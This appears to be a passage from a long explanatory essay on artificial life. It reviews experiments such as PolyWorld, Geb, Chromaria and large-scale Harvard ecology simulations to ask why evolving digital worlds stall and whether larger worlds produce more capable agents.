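Whenever a processor was free, it picked four creatures from a population of 576 and trained a mutated copy of the fittest one, which then replaced the oldest member of the population. Training every creature in a generation before breeding any of them would have left many processors idle. A typical run took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors and covered about ten generations. It trained 4,000 bodies for 5 million steps of interaction with the world each, or 20 billion steps in total, so nearly all the computation went into learning.

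Gupta and colleagues evolved creatures in three environments: flat ground, rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, and rough ground where the creature also had to push a box to a target. On flat ground, creatures moved by repeatedly falling forward and catching themselves, or walked somewhat like lizards. Those on rough ground were often similar but steadier, with two matching limbs to break a fall instead of one. The box-pushers evolved arms that reached forward like pincers.

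To test whether harder worlds produce better bodies in general, the team trained ten of the best bodies from each environment from scratch on eight new tasks, such as escaping from a hollow, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing world did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight. With only a fifth as much training, bodies from both of the rougher worlds had a clearer advantage. Bodies that evolved in harder worlds therefore made new tasks easier to learn.

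In all three environments, evolution quickly favoured bodies that learn faster. Later generations needed less training to reach a level only the best quarter of the original population had reached. Learning speed was not part of the score, but every creature had the same amount of training, so those that learned quickly tended to finish with higher rewards. The bodies also became more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control. Biologists call this kind of shift towards faster learning the Baldwin effect. James Mark Baldwin suggested in the 1890s that abilities ancestors had to learn can gradually become easier to acquire, or even innate, without offspring inheriting what their parents learned.

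The main limitation for anyone hoping to evolve intelligence is that the brains did not evolve. All the creatures used a learning method that people had designed, and they differed only in how well their bodies suited it. Gupta and colleagues call the result "morphological intelligence", which they define by how much a body helps its owner learn. A good pair of arms would count under this definition, even though it would not help a creature solve a reasoning puzzle.

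Learning can reduce the number of generations needed to evolve fast robots. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), simulated robots that learned reached the same speeds after 8 generations as those without learning reached after 21. By the end, the learners were three to four times as fast as the non-learners. But each learner needs many more trials than a robot that runs its inherited controller once, so fewer generations do not necessarily mean less computation.

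Better hardware can make those trials faster. In 2023 Nair, Shafiee and Wong introduced DARLEI, which evolves the same kind of bodies but simulates many copies of a creature at once on a graphics processor. On one workstation it ran more than 20 times as fast as earlier work that needed a large cluster. But as with Sims's creatures, the bodies that evolved were good at their task without being very diverse. Creatures also met only others with the same body. Nair and colleagues hoped that richer environments and encounters between different kinds of body would increase diversity.

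### Evolving eyes

Sims gave his creatures ready-made light sensors, and most later projects have also supplied the senses. A group led from MIT let the eyes evolve along with the brains and behaviour. Agents that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, rather like an insect's compound eye. Agents that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp, more camera-like eyes. When the genome allowed material that bends light, lenses evolved as well, because they let an eye collect more light without blurring the image. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), a study of how colour vision evolved, cites such experiments, whose tasks included finding a route, telling food from poison and tracking a target, as evidence that different tasks lead to different visual systems.

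These experiments partly address Taylor's complaint that digital evolution had neglected the senses. But the programmers had already simulated light and provided the parts of an eye, and they rewarded tasks for which seeing was obviously useful. The results are good evidence that selection can shape a sense to suit a task, but much weaker evidence that creatures would evolve eyes in a world where nobody had planned for them.

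### PolyWorld, a world without a score

None of the scored creatures had to feed itself or find a mate. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, built a world where creatures had to do both, and he hoped it would be a first step towards artificial intelligence. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes this world as a flat plane with growing food, a few walls and a population of simple coloured shapes.

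To give each creature sight, the computer drew a small picture of the world from the creature's position at every step and fed one row of the pixels into its brain. The brain controlled seven actions, each with a single neuron: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening the field of view, and brightening a patch on the front of the body. A creature looked redder when it was ready to fight and bluer when it was ready to mate, so others could in principle see its intentions and respond.

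Every action and every neuron used energy. Creatures replaced the energy by eating, and a creature that died became food. Two creatures reproduced when they overlapped and both activated their mating neurons, and they gave some of their energy to the offspring. Large, strong creatures had an advantage in fights but used more energy.

The genome set the creature's size, strength, top speed and maximum lifespan, along with the general plan of its brain. It did not list every connection. For each pair of neuron groups, it specified how densely to connect them, how orderly the connections should be and how fast they should learn. A brain of 185 neurons therefore needed about 2,100 genes, while Yaeger's earlier method needed 40,000 for a brain of 200. Connection strengths started at random and changed during life by a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

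new strength = old strength + *η*(*aᵢ* − ½)(*aⱼ* − ½)

Here *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the activity levels of the two neurons, between 0 and 1, and *η* is the learning rate in the genome. The connection grows stronger when both neurons are active or both are quiet, and weaker when one is active and the other is quiet. Unlike reinforcement learning, this rule uses no reward signal, so it could help a creature only if evolution had wired the brain in a way that made these changes useful.

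If PolyWorld's initial creatures could not keep their numbers up, the program scored them on eating, mating, moving and staying alive, and bred those that did best. Once a population could sustain itself, the program stopped choosing which creatures to breed, and only survival and reproduction mattered. Some runs never reached that stage. A large world had just over 300 creatures, and 500 generations took about a week.

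The first successful population ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. This was enough, according to the captions on *Polyworld Movies*, a page of clips from the simulations, because the edges of the world wrapped around and the creatures often bumped into the plentiful food and mates. Other populations circled the edge of the world, where they found mates and the remains of earlier runners. When the edges were deadly drops, a population evolved that avoided them by spinning rapidly.

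Another group, which Yaeger called the "indolent cannibals", stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them. They were most common in early versions, where parents gave none of their own energy to their young, so each birth added free energy to the world, much as twitching did for Sims's swimmers. After Yaeger corrected this, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, in corners. It still evolved when dead creatures left no food, so free energy was not the only cause. Yaeger concluded that the main advantage was having mates nearby.

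More interesting behaviour evolved in some worlds. Creatures sped up when they saw something, ran away from attackers or fought back, and slowed down to graze when they reached food. In the latest run that Yaeger reported, some sought out food and circled it while they ate, and others followed one another in small swarms. Nobody had programmed these responses or rewarded them with a score. Yaeger identified them by watching and had not yet analysed the creatures' brains. Following another creature may require only a tendency to turn towards bright objects. He considered the creatures at best as intelligent as the simplest animals.

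PolyWorld's creatures differed from Sims's partly because of selection and partly because of what each designer built in. Sims's creatures had to evolve the ability to move, and the score determined what they should use it for. PolyWorld's creatures could move from birth by activating one neuron, so evolution could shape when they moved, what they approached and when they ran away. That made their behaviour more like an animal's daily life, though each action was extremely simple. Neither world required a creature to both control a difficult body and decide how to live.

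### Why the brains stopped growing more complex

A rise in complexity does not prove that selection favoured it. If the first creatures have nearly the simplest brains possible, random changes will make brains more complex on average, because there is hardly any room to become simpler. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, found a way to separate the effect of selection from that of random change.

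They first ran PolyWorld normally and recorded every birth and death, then ran it again from the same starting point with natural selection switched off. Whenever a birth had occurred in the first run, the program bred two creatures chosen at random, and whenever a creature had died, it killed one at random. The two runs therefore had identical population sizes and similar amounts of mutation, but in the second run a creature's behaviour had no effect on how many offspring it left. They made ten such pairs of runs, each about 400 generations long.

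Their measure of complexity used the recorded activity of every neuron during a creature's life, apart from the input neurons:

*C* = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*xᵢ* | all the others)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole brain's activity, a measure of how unpredictable that activity is. The second term adds up the part of each neuron's activity that can't be predicted from the other neurons. If all the neurons act independently, the two terms are equal and *C* is zero. If they all do exactly the same thing, *C* is no greater than the entropy of one neuron. *C* is high only when neurons share information but still behave differently from one another.

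For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with natural selection than without it. The original creatures could not reproduce quickly enough to survive, so better brains gave a clear advantage. Under natural selection, the rise then slowed and stopped. The randomly bred populations caught up by around step 7,000 and stayed ahead until the end, at step 30,000, with an average complexity of about 0.33, compared with 0.28 with selection. Once a population's behaviour was "good enough", most changes to the brain made things worse, and natural selection removed them.

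Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, links the levelling-off to what the creatures were doing. Food grew in two patches at opposite ends of the world, 80% in one and 20% in the other. By about step 4,000, most creatures lived in the patches, in roughly the same proportions as the food, and this changed little after step 7,000. They needed only to stay there and keep trying to eat and mate. The random populations never settled in this way, although their brains became more complex, so greater complexity by itself did not make creatures better at living in the world.

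In a further run, Yaeger dropped natural selection and used complexity as the fitness function. Average complexity rose to about 0.9, three times the level under natural selection. Most of the creatures ended up spinning in tight circles, ignoring food and each other. Spinning gave them a constantly changing but partly predictable view, which probably raised their complexity. Their behaviour later became more varied, but they still did not look for food. Experimenters who want intelligence therefore cannot simply select for a statistic that intelligent brains tend to have.

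These runs also rule out two simple explanations for the stall. Energy use did not limit brain size, because Yaeger had set neurons and connections to use no energy in these experiments. The genome did not limit complexity either, since selecting for complexity produced much higher values with the same genome. The most likely explanation is that a more complex brain offered no further advantage. In three of the ten runs with natural selection, however, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had evolved and spread.

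Yaeger and colleagues expected that a richer environment, with more kinds of interaction and more ways to survive, would produce more complex brains. Later PolyWorld experiments give this some support. As survival became harder, the evolved networks differed more from randomly bred ones, including in how effectively they processed information.

In 1994, Yaeger imagined running PolyWorld with a million creatures, each with a million neurons, for a million generations. He estimated this would take about ten billion times more computing power and hoped it might produce "several new species of computational lab rats every week". His figure assumes computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If the brains stayed as densely connected as before, it would grow with the square of that number, and the experiment would need a few thousand times more computing power than he estimated. Each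 creature would also have far fewer neurons than a real rat, which has about 200 million.

Ten billion times the computing power is no longer far-fetched. A workstation processor of the early 1990s could do perhaps ten million operations a second, and ten billion times that is very roughly what a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. But in the world with two patches of food, natural selection did not make full use of the 217 neurons a brain could have, even when extra neurons carried no penalty. Giving those creatures a million neurons each would be pointless unless they also had something harder to do.

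## Why do the runs stop producing anything new?

Researchers have not settled on a cause, partly because they disagree about how to recognise a stall. The best-supported explanation is that the creatures run out of new ways to benefit from being different. Limits on population size and brain size also hold evolution back, but raising both limits in one well-studied world increased its creatures' complexity only very slowly.

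### Counting what lasts

Mutation keeps producing new genomes even when none is useful, so a stalled run can still seem to be producing something new. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting only the novelties that last. The experimenter decides what to treat as a component, such as a gene, a genome or a species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. Selection tends to remove harmful components, so one that lasts a long time is probably useful.

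Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used the counters to calculate three figures:

- diversity, the number of components present
- mean activity, the total of their counters divided by the diversity
- new activity, the total of only those counters that have recently become high enough to suggest a useful component, again divided by the diversity.

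Suppose a tiny world contains three genes at step 10. Gene A has been there since step 1, gene B since step 5 and gene C since step 9, so their counters read 10, 6 and 2. Another gene lasted seven steps and died out, so it no longer counts. The diversity is 3, the total activity is 18 and the mean activity is 6.

A useless gene can also last for a while by luck. To measure this, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" alongside the main simulation, with the same timing of births and deaths but no selection, like Yaeger's randomly bred PolyWorld populations. If the genes in the shadow have counters of 3, 2 and 1, their mean is 2, so luck accounts for 2 of the main simulation's mean of 6 and selection for the other 4. Counters of up to 3 are no evidence that a gene is useful, so the experimenter might treat counters from 4 to 7 as new. Only gene B is in that range, so the new activity is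 its counter divided by the number of genes, or 6 ÷ 3 = 2.

A stall shows up in how these figures change. If genes A and B survive to step 20 and nothing else does, mean activity rises to 18 but new activity falls to zero, because the world is only preserving what it already had. If useful new genes keep appearing but push out the old ones, new activity stays positive while mean activity levels off. Bedau and colleagues sorted long runs into three classes, after allowing for the shadow:

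| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptation | Limited | Zero | Zero | Any neutral shadow |
| 2. Bounded | Limited | Positive | Limited | Echo, at some settings |
| 3. Unbounded | Keeps growing | Positive | Limited | The fossil record |

In Echo, a simulated world by the computer scientist John Holland, agents fight, trade and mate if the strings of letters they carry match. Echo never got beyond class 2, and with very high or very low mutation rates it was no different from its shadow. The fossil record reached class 3 because the number of families of living things has kept growing since the Cambrian period. Bedau and colleagues used no shadow for the fossil record, since a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving fossils. They acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates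 the growth. They suspected that no artificial world of the time belonged in class 3.

### Geb, the world that passed

Alastair Channon built a world called Geb that did pass. It is a 20-by-20 grid whose edges wrap around, and each square can hold one agent, so there are never more than 400. Geb has no food and no fitness function. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, mate with the agent in front of it or kill that agent. A neural network of up to 20 neurons chooses among these actions, and its only inputs are signals from the networks of nearby agents. The genome is a string of bits that gives the rules for growing the network. Agents do not learn during their lives.

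Most runs began with agents that just moved forward and killed. The first species to dominate was similar in every run. Its members turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill, and signals from their neighbours kept them turning. An attacker had to time its approach exactly or spiral in faster than they turned. The circling agents also mated with their victims just before killing them, and the offspring usually appeared on the far side, out of the killer's way.

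The killing left empty squares where other agents could live for a while. Some of these agents evolved into what Channon called rebels, which picked up the spinners' signals, turned to face them and held that direction while trying to kill and mate. New species seemed to appear after the rebels, but Channon could not work out what they were doing.

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon treated the rules for growing networks as components. A typical run lasted 6 million time steps and included more than 580 million births. New activity stayed positive and mean activity kept rising, well above the shadow's. Diversity did not grow, because a world of 400 agents has room for only one or two species at a time. Bedau and colleagues had noted that a rising mean would also make total activity grow without limit, but had never seen this happen.

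After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for flaws in the test and found two. Over a long run, the shadow drifts so far from the real population that it no longer shows what luck would do to the real genes. And a single gene that never dies out can keep raising the mean forever, even if nothing else improves. He therefore reset the shadow every 1,000 steps to match the real population. A gene now gained a point only if it survived in the real population and disappeared from the shadow, and it lost a point if the reverse happened. He also checked the median activity. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs. In three of the others the population nearly died out, and in two the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

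### Why passing did not settle the matter

Many researchers still did not accept that Geb was open-ended in the way that nature is. Stanley, Lehman and Soros point out in *Open-endedness* (2017) that observers of worlds like Geb could see creatures learn to chase each other, but little else of interest. Channon could not reply with a list of later inventions because he found it impossible in practice to identify new behaviours in Geb, let alone understand them.

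The revised test also has a loophole. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2018) notes that if just over half the genes are essential and never change, the median will rise for ever, even if the other genes keep replacing one another without making any progress.

Researchers disagree about how easily a dull system can pass the test. Dolson and colleagues think it is relatively easy and cite 1999 work by Carlo Maley. Channon replies that Maley's models did not pass, because one had less new activity than its shadow and the other had lower mean activity. Stout and Spector later tried to get deliberately unlifelike systems through the test and failed. The test therefore seems fairly hard for a dull system to pass, but a pass means only that selection keeps finding and preserving useful genes, which in Geb could include genes that helped an agent spin.

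No finite run can show that anything grows without limit, and every computer runs out of memory. David Ackley suggested a practical alternative called indefinite scalability, which means that giving a system more resources raises any ceiling it reaches. Channon tried this in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). He measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that helped to build its network. He varied the world's capacity from 100 to 6,400 agents and the limit on neurons from 20 to 160, and made 20 runs at each combination of settings. The run times were measured in years.

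When Channon raised only one of the limits, complexity eventually levelled off. When he raised both, the complexity of the most complex agents kept growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the lower limit. Each doubling therefore added the same amount of complexity. If doubling both limits added one gene, adding ten genes would take about 1,000 times as many agents with 1,000 times as many neurons each, which is at least a million times the computation.

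### Other measures and definitions

Dolson and colleagues think open-endedness is a matter of degree, so their toolbox sets no threshold for it. It separately measures whether the population keeps changing, whether the changes are new, how complex its members are, and how varied the community is. Novelty requires change, and lasting growth in complexity or variety requires novelty. They would like to add a measure for transitions in which separate individuals combine into one, as cells did when they formed bodies. Their method does not need a shadow run, which is hard to build for many systems. It can also show that a world is still changing but has stopped becoming more complex, a distinction that is lost when a world is assigned to a single class.

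Taylor instead distinguishes three kinds of novelty. Exploratory novelty is a new arrangement of what a world already contains, such as a longer leg. Expansive novelty opens up possibilities that were out of reach, and transformational novelty is so different that describing it requires a new concept. A counter goes up by one per step for all three. Bedau and colleagues admitted a related weakness. Someone has to choose the components before calculating the statistics, so an entirely new kind of component would show up only indirectly. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a world inhabited by language models, most definitions of open-endedness have this problem because they require researchers to say in advance what kind of novelty to look for.

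Adams and colleagues proposed a definition that doesn't require choosing components. A closed system with fixed rules and a finite number of states must eventually repeat itself. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have about a million possible states (2²⁰), so on their own they would start repeating within about a million steps. Adams and colleagues call evolution unbounded if organisms in a larger world go longer without repeating their states or rules than an equivalent isolated system could.

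This definition is precise but hard to use. With only 100 on/off parts, the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, so nobody could check it in a sizeable world. Avoiding repetition is also different from inventing something. *PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to a four-legged robot that sets its own goals each day in an office building, and argues that the robot qualifies if it generates new goals without end and never repeats its path. But a real robot never takes exactly the same path twice, even when it repeats an errand.

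Stanley and colleagues suspect that judging what counts as an innovation will always be partly subjective. For example, gears on a bicycle count as an innovation only if there are hills and somebody wants to climb them. Other researchers work without an agreed definition. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) acknowledges the problem, then ranks Lenia patterns on several measures at once. This produced a varied population, and the paper suggests that the method might sustain innovation.

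### What could cause a stall

One possible cause is the experimenter's goal. A half-formed wing does not help an animal run, so a program that breeds the fastest runners will discard it, along with everything it might have led to. Stanley and Lehman's alternative, novelty search, ignores performance and breeds whichever creatures behave least like those that came before. Simulated two-legged robots bred with novelty search evolved the ability to walk, and on average they walked better than robots bred for walking.

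But goals cannot be the whole explanation, because Tierra and PolyWorld stalled under natural selection alone. Stanley and colleagues also concede that even novelty search stops producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many places to go in a maze and sensible ways for a robot to walk.

Runs would also stall if their genomes could not describe anything more complex. The limit on neurons mattered in Geb, because making the world larger without raising that limit soon stopped helping. But raising the limit alone stopped helping too, and PolyWorld's brains levelled off well below what their genome allowed. Room to grow is therefore necessary, but it was not enough in these worlds.

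The ability to combine may matter more than the ability to get longer. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that variation, heredity and selection are enough only for a limited kind of evolution, and that a continuous stream of new solutions also requires individuals to split, merge and cooperate. The paper tests these conditions against the history of life and culture, but does not add them to a stalled simulated world to see whether it recovers. There is reason for caution, because Ray's many-celled programs in Network Tierra began with cells that already worked together and evolved only a little further.

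Perhaps the runs were just too short. A stall and a long wait look the same from outside. If useful innovations arrive at random, once every *w* steps on average, the chance of seeing none in *T* steps is

*P* = *e*^(−*T*/*w*)

This probability is still 5% when *T* is three times *w*. A million steps without an innovation therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only average waits shorter than about 330,000 steps. In three of Yaeger's ten PolyWorld runs, complexity started rising again after a long pause. But longer runs did not help in Tierra, and Geb's ceilings remained even in runs that took years.

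The evidence that small worlds do harm is clearer. In one of Geb's failed runs, a freak mutation apparently spread through the only species, leaving agents that turned and tried to kill but never mated or moved forward. When Channon added a few agents from other runs, they quickly replaced this population. A world large enough to hold several species might have recovered by itself. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites the later experiments with larger worlds as evidence that a lack of computing power is at least partly holding artificial life back. That is a fair reading, but the slow growth in those experiments suggests that enlarging a world without changing anything else takes a lot of computing power for what it achieves.

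Most of the runs seem to have stopped producing anything new because their worlds offered too few ways to survive and reproduce. Tierra rewarded little except copying, and PolyWorld rewarded little except staying near food. Taylor complains in *Creativity in Evolution* that the theory behind such worlds concentrated on how individuals reproduce and included little about how to build their environment. *TerraLingua* similarly blames worlds that are too "thin" for adaptations to build on one another.

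Adding more opportunities by hand only postpones the stall, because any list a designer writes will run out, as Avida's did. On Earth, living things created opportunities for one another. Stanley and colleagues point out that giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees. They conclude that the most powerful kind of evolution has to produce new problems as well as new solutions.

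The surroundings do not have to be elaborate. Richard Lenski, whose team also ran the Avida experiment, has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in laboratory flasks for more than 60,000 generations. Dolson and colleagues believe that these bacteria meet all four of their criteria. The bacteria's fitness has kept rising, and in at least one population strains came to specialise in different resources, some feeding on substances that others released. But the bacteria started with thousands of genes and with real chemistry, in which one strain's waste can be another's food, whereas in a simulated world waste is useful only if the programmer's rules make it so.

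### Chromaria and its four conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, built a world called Chromaria to test ideas like these by experiment. They proposed that open-ended evolution needs four things:

1. Individuals must meet some non-trivial requirement before they can reproduce, and the first individual must already meet it.
2. New kinds of individual must create new ways to meet the requirement.
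3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. There must be no built-in limit on how large and complex individuals can become.

On Earth, the requirement is to survive and make a copy of oneself. Soros and Stanley think almost any meaningful task would do, as long as it keeps the population from falling into trivial behaviour. They included individual choice because otherwise a designer would have to match individuals with opportunities that do not exist yet. They deliberately left out competition and fitness. They did not claim to know whether the four conditions are enough.

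Chromaria is meant to satisfy all four conditions while being as unlike Earth as possible. It is a flat picture, white in the middle with bands of colour around the edge. Each creature is a patch of coloured pixels with a compass and 100 colour sensors, half under its body and half in front. Its neural network can have up to about 30,000 connections. The creature starts at the centre and has 200 time steps to find a place to plant itself, with only one attempt at planting.

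Planting succeeds if the creature's colours are close enough to those of the ground under its sensors. The program sorts the pixels of each into eight basic colours, works out the proportions and adds up the differences between them. The total must be less than 1. A creature that is half blue and half magenta could plant on ground that is 60% blue and 40% magenta, where the total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. It would fail on plain white ground, where the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.

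A creature that plants successfully stays where it is for the rest of the run, and its colours become part of the ground. Later creatures can then plant on it, even if no part of the original world had those colours. The 100 most recent planters take turns producing one mutated offspring each. They do not fight, eat or compete for the right to reproduce. To get started, Soros and Stanley bred a body by hand and used novelty search to find a brain that could plant it.

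To remove the second condition, they made planted creatures invisible to others, leaving only the original border and background to match. They did ten runs with this change and ten without, split between two starting creatures, and each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. The creatures developed new colours and spread into new parts of the world in every normal run, but in none of the runs with invisible creatures. The positions of creatures along their routes also varied more in the normal runs, 2.5 times as much for one starting creature and 3.4 times as much for the other. In one of the two worlds, a new type of creature that was mostly black tended to form a ring around the middle.

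Soros, Cheney and Stanley then varied the first condition in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016). They made 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each, with different rules for how closely a creature had to match the ground. To measure variety, they divided all possible mixtures of red, green and blue into 216 groups and counted how many appeared during a run.

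| Match required | Runs | Colour groups reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5%, as in 2014 | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour, with some disorder |
| None | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped planting |

When every creature could reproduce regardless of what it did, nothing preserved the ability to plant. Creatures began crashing into walls, and eventually none of them tried to plant, so the visible world stopped changing. Their body colours still covered all 216 groups, so whether a run appears to have stopped producing anything new can depend heavily on what the experimenter measures. In contrast, with any of the three matching rules, the proportion of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over the run.

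The percentages make the rules sound stricter than they were. They were calculated as if the largest possible difference were 8, one for each colour, but two sets of proportions can differ by at most 2. A required match of 87.5% therefore allows half the greatest possible difference. If the 75% rule worked the same way, it would have excluded only creatures that had no colour in common with the ground. Even this weak requirement kept creatures planting.

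*Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) reports further experiments in Chromaria. According to Dolson and colleagues, these also tested the condition that individuals make their own decisions, and gave strong evidence that Chromaria needs the first three conditions to keep changing and producing novelty. Stanley has since relaxed the condition about decisions, and now thinks individuals might not need to choose if each can interact with all the others.

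### How much can one world prove?

Chromaria's creatures diversified without hunting, fighting, copying themselves or competing to reproduce. This one example is enough to show that evolution can produce at least that much variety without any of these, which is useful to know because most designers of artificial worlds have assumed that competition has to drive them.

Showing that a condition is necessary everywhere is much harder. Removing it from Chromaria shows only that Chromaria depends on it, and for the second condition that dependence follows almost directly from the rules. If creatures can plant only where the colours match, and cannot match one another, they have nowhere new to plant. The variety of their routes is also a lenient test, since new places to plant will naturally spread the creatures out. Although the normal runs were still changing when they ended, nobody has shown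 that they would have kept changing indefinitely.

The conditions are also too vague to predict which worlds will stall. PolyWorld stalled even though its creatures had to survive and find a mate, chose their own actions, and had brains with room to grow. They were also part of one another's environment, as mates, enemies and food. Soros and Stanley could answer that simply bumping into one another is too limited to create new opportunities, which is an example they give of what might go wrong. But if any stall can be blamed on opportunities that were not new enough, the theory can only explain failures after they happen. A better test would be to add the missing condition to each of several unrelated worlds that have stalled and see whether evolution starts again.

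Even a world that keeps creating opportunities may not reward intelligence. In Chromaria, a newly planted creature provides new colours to match, but they aren't necessarily harder to find. Late in the runs with the 87.5% rule, the ground became so colourful that its signals were hard to tell apart. Some creatures still steered by what they saw, but others ignored colour, moved in a smooth arc and planted when their compass reached a particular heading.

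## Do larger worlds produce more capable agents?

Larger worlds have so far made useful behaviour evolve more reliably and populations less likely to die out, but there is little sign that they have made individual agents more capable. The best evidence comes from a Harvard team that evolved more than 60,000 agents at a time on a single chip. Their agents evolved to make trips inland for food and to find food by sight, which is not far beyond what a few hundred creatures did in PolyWorld in 1994.

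### The Harvard worlds

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) examines which behaviours depend on the size of a world and its population. The simulated world is a grid in which every cell has a height, and water runs downhill into the low cells. Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses a little water and energy. Bodies are made of biomass, so an agent has to collect enough to give to its offspring before it can reproduce. Total biomass never changes, and when an agent dies, everything it was carrying drops into the cell where it stood. Agents use up energy, which grows slowly on biomass lying on the ground.

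An agent can rest, turn, step forward, eat, reproduce or attack. At full strength, an attack kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. All agents sense their own age, health and supplies, and the resources in their cell. In some experiments they also have a compass that shows which of four directions they are facing, or can see a seven-by-seven patch of the world around them.

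Each agent has its own neural network, usually with about 22,500 adjustable numbers. The network has no memory, so an agent's choice depends only on what it senses at that moment and on chance. The network doesn't change during the agent's life. Offspring inherit a copy of the parent's network with a small random change to every number, and there is no fitness function.

The worlds ranged from 64 by 64 cells to 1024 by 1024. The smallest started with 128 agents and the largest with 32,768, which is the same number per cell. Runs lasted 2 million steps unless the population died out first, and the team usually made four runs of each set-up.

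### Trips inland

In the beach experiment, the world was part water and part dry land. Bejjani and colleagues describe a typical run without a compass on a 256-by-256 grid. Every agent that started on land died for lack of water within 5,000 steps, while those in the water multiplied. Now and then one of them wandered ashore, could not find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on the land. Each death like this left less food in the water. By step 50,000 the biomass on land had nearly doubled, and by step 125,000 almost all the world's biomass was there. The last agent died around step 185,000, although the world still contained all the biomass it had started with.

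A run with a compass began the same way, but some agents used the compass to drift into the corners of the world, where they were safer. Around step 150,000, some agents started walking inland to eat and then returning to the water, which the team calls "mining". By step 200,000 the miners had cleared the whole beach, and the population stayed fairly stable until the end.

Generations of lost agents had built up a rich, unplanned store of food on land, available to any agent that could find its way back to the water. But mining this food may take only a very simple rule. An agent can sense how much water it is carrying and which way it is facing, so if the sea is to the west, it could walk east when it has plenty of water and west when it runs low.

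Results from other landscapes fit this explanation. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads to water. Populations with a compass mined in all eight runs there, and none died out. Around a lake or a channel, no rule this simple leads to water, and populations with a compass mined in five of eight runs and died out in three.

### What changed with size

The team counted a run as mining if the biomass lying on land fell at least 10% below its highest level. The last column of the table gives the average size of the first such fall in the runs with a compass.

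| Grid | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass | Fall in biomass on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 82% |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 58% |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 45% |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 20% |
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 14% |

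Larger worlds helped populations survive. Among populations without a compass, none in 128-by-128 worlds lasted 100,000 steps, three of the four in 512-by-512 worlds lasted more than 900,000, and all four in the largest worlds survived to the end. Mining also evolved more reliably in larger worlds, but it does not require a large world, because populations with a compass evolved it in half of the smallest ones.

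The miners in larger worlds also cleared a smaller share of the land, probably because the middle of a large beach is too far from water for an agent to get there and back. In the largest worlds, the first fall in biomass was between 11% and 16%, only just enough to count. In one of these worlds, biomass later built up again at the ends of the beach, and groups of agents there resumed mining.

The paper's main text gives conflicting accounts of whether mining evolves sooner in larger worlds. According to one sentence, it evolves sooner in small worlds, and according to the next, much sooner in large ones. The appendix supports the second claim. The team ran 128 simulations in 128 by 128 worlds and 64 in 512 by 512 worlds, half of them with a compass. They then estimated how likely each event, mining or extinction, was to happen in the next moment if it had not happened yet. Mining was about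 6 times as likely in the larger worlds, and extinction was 25 times less likely. A compass made mining about 35 times as likely.

Larger worlds are more likely to produce mining, but there is no clear sign that successful runs start mining sooner in them. In the runs in the table that mined with a compass, mining began at step 40,000 on average in the smallest worlds, 85,000 in the middle size and 56,000 in the largest. (The paper gives 34,000 for the largest, which does not match its own four runs.) Many small populations died before they could start mining, and they would lower the calculated rate for small worlds if the calculation kept counting them as not having mined yet.

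### Why more room helps

A larger world has more births and so more mutations. Its larger population is also less likely to be wiped out by "something pathological early on", as Aaron Walsman, who led the project, explains in John's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute.

Bejjani and colleagues also checked whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 runs at 512 by 512, 16 runs at 256 by 256 and 64 runs at 128 by 128, so each group had the same total area and number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones. It evolved unreliably in the smallest worlds, and many populations there died out. The team concluded that larger worlds change how the ecology works.

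The results do rule out simple averaging. But a large world might still behave like many small ones whose inhabitants can spread from one to another. Suppose mining has an even chance of evolving in a patch of 128 by 128 cells, and that it spreads everywhere once it has evolved anywhere. A 256-by-256 world contains four such patches, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

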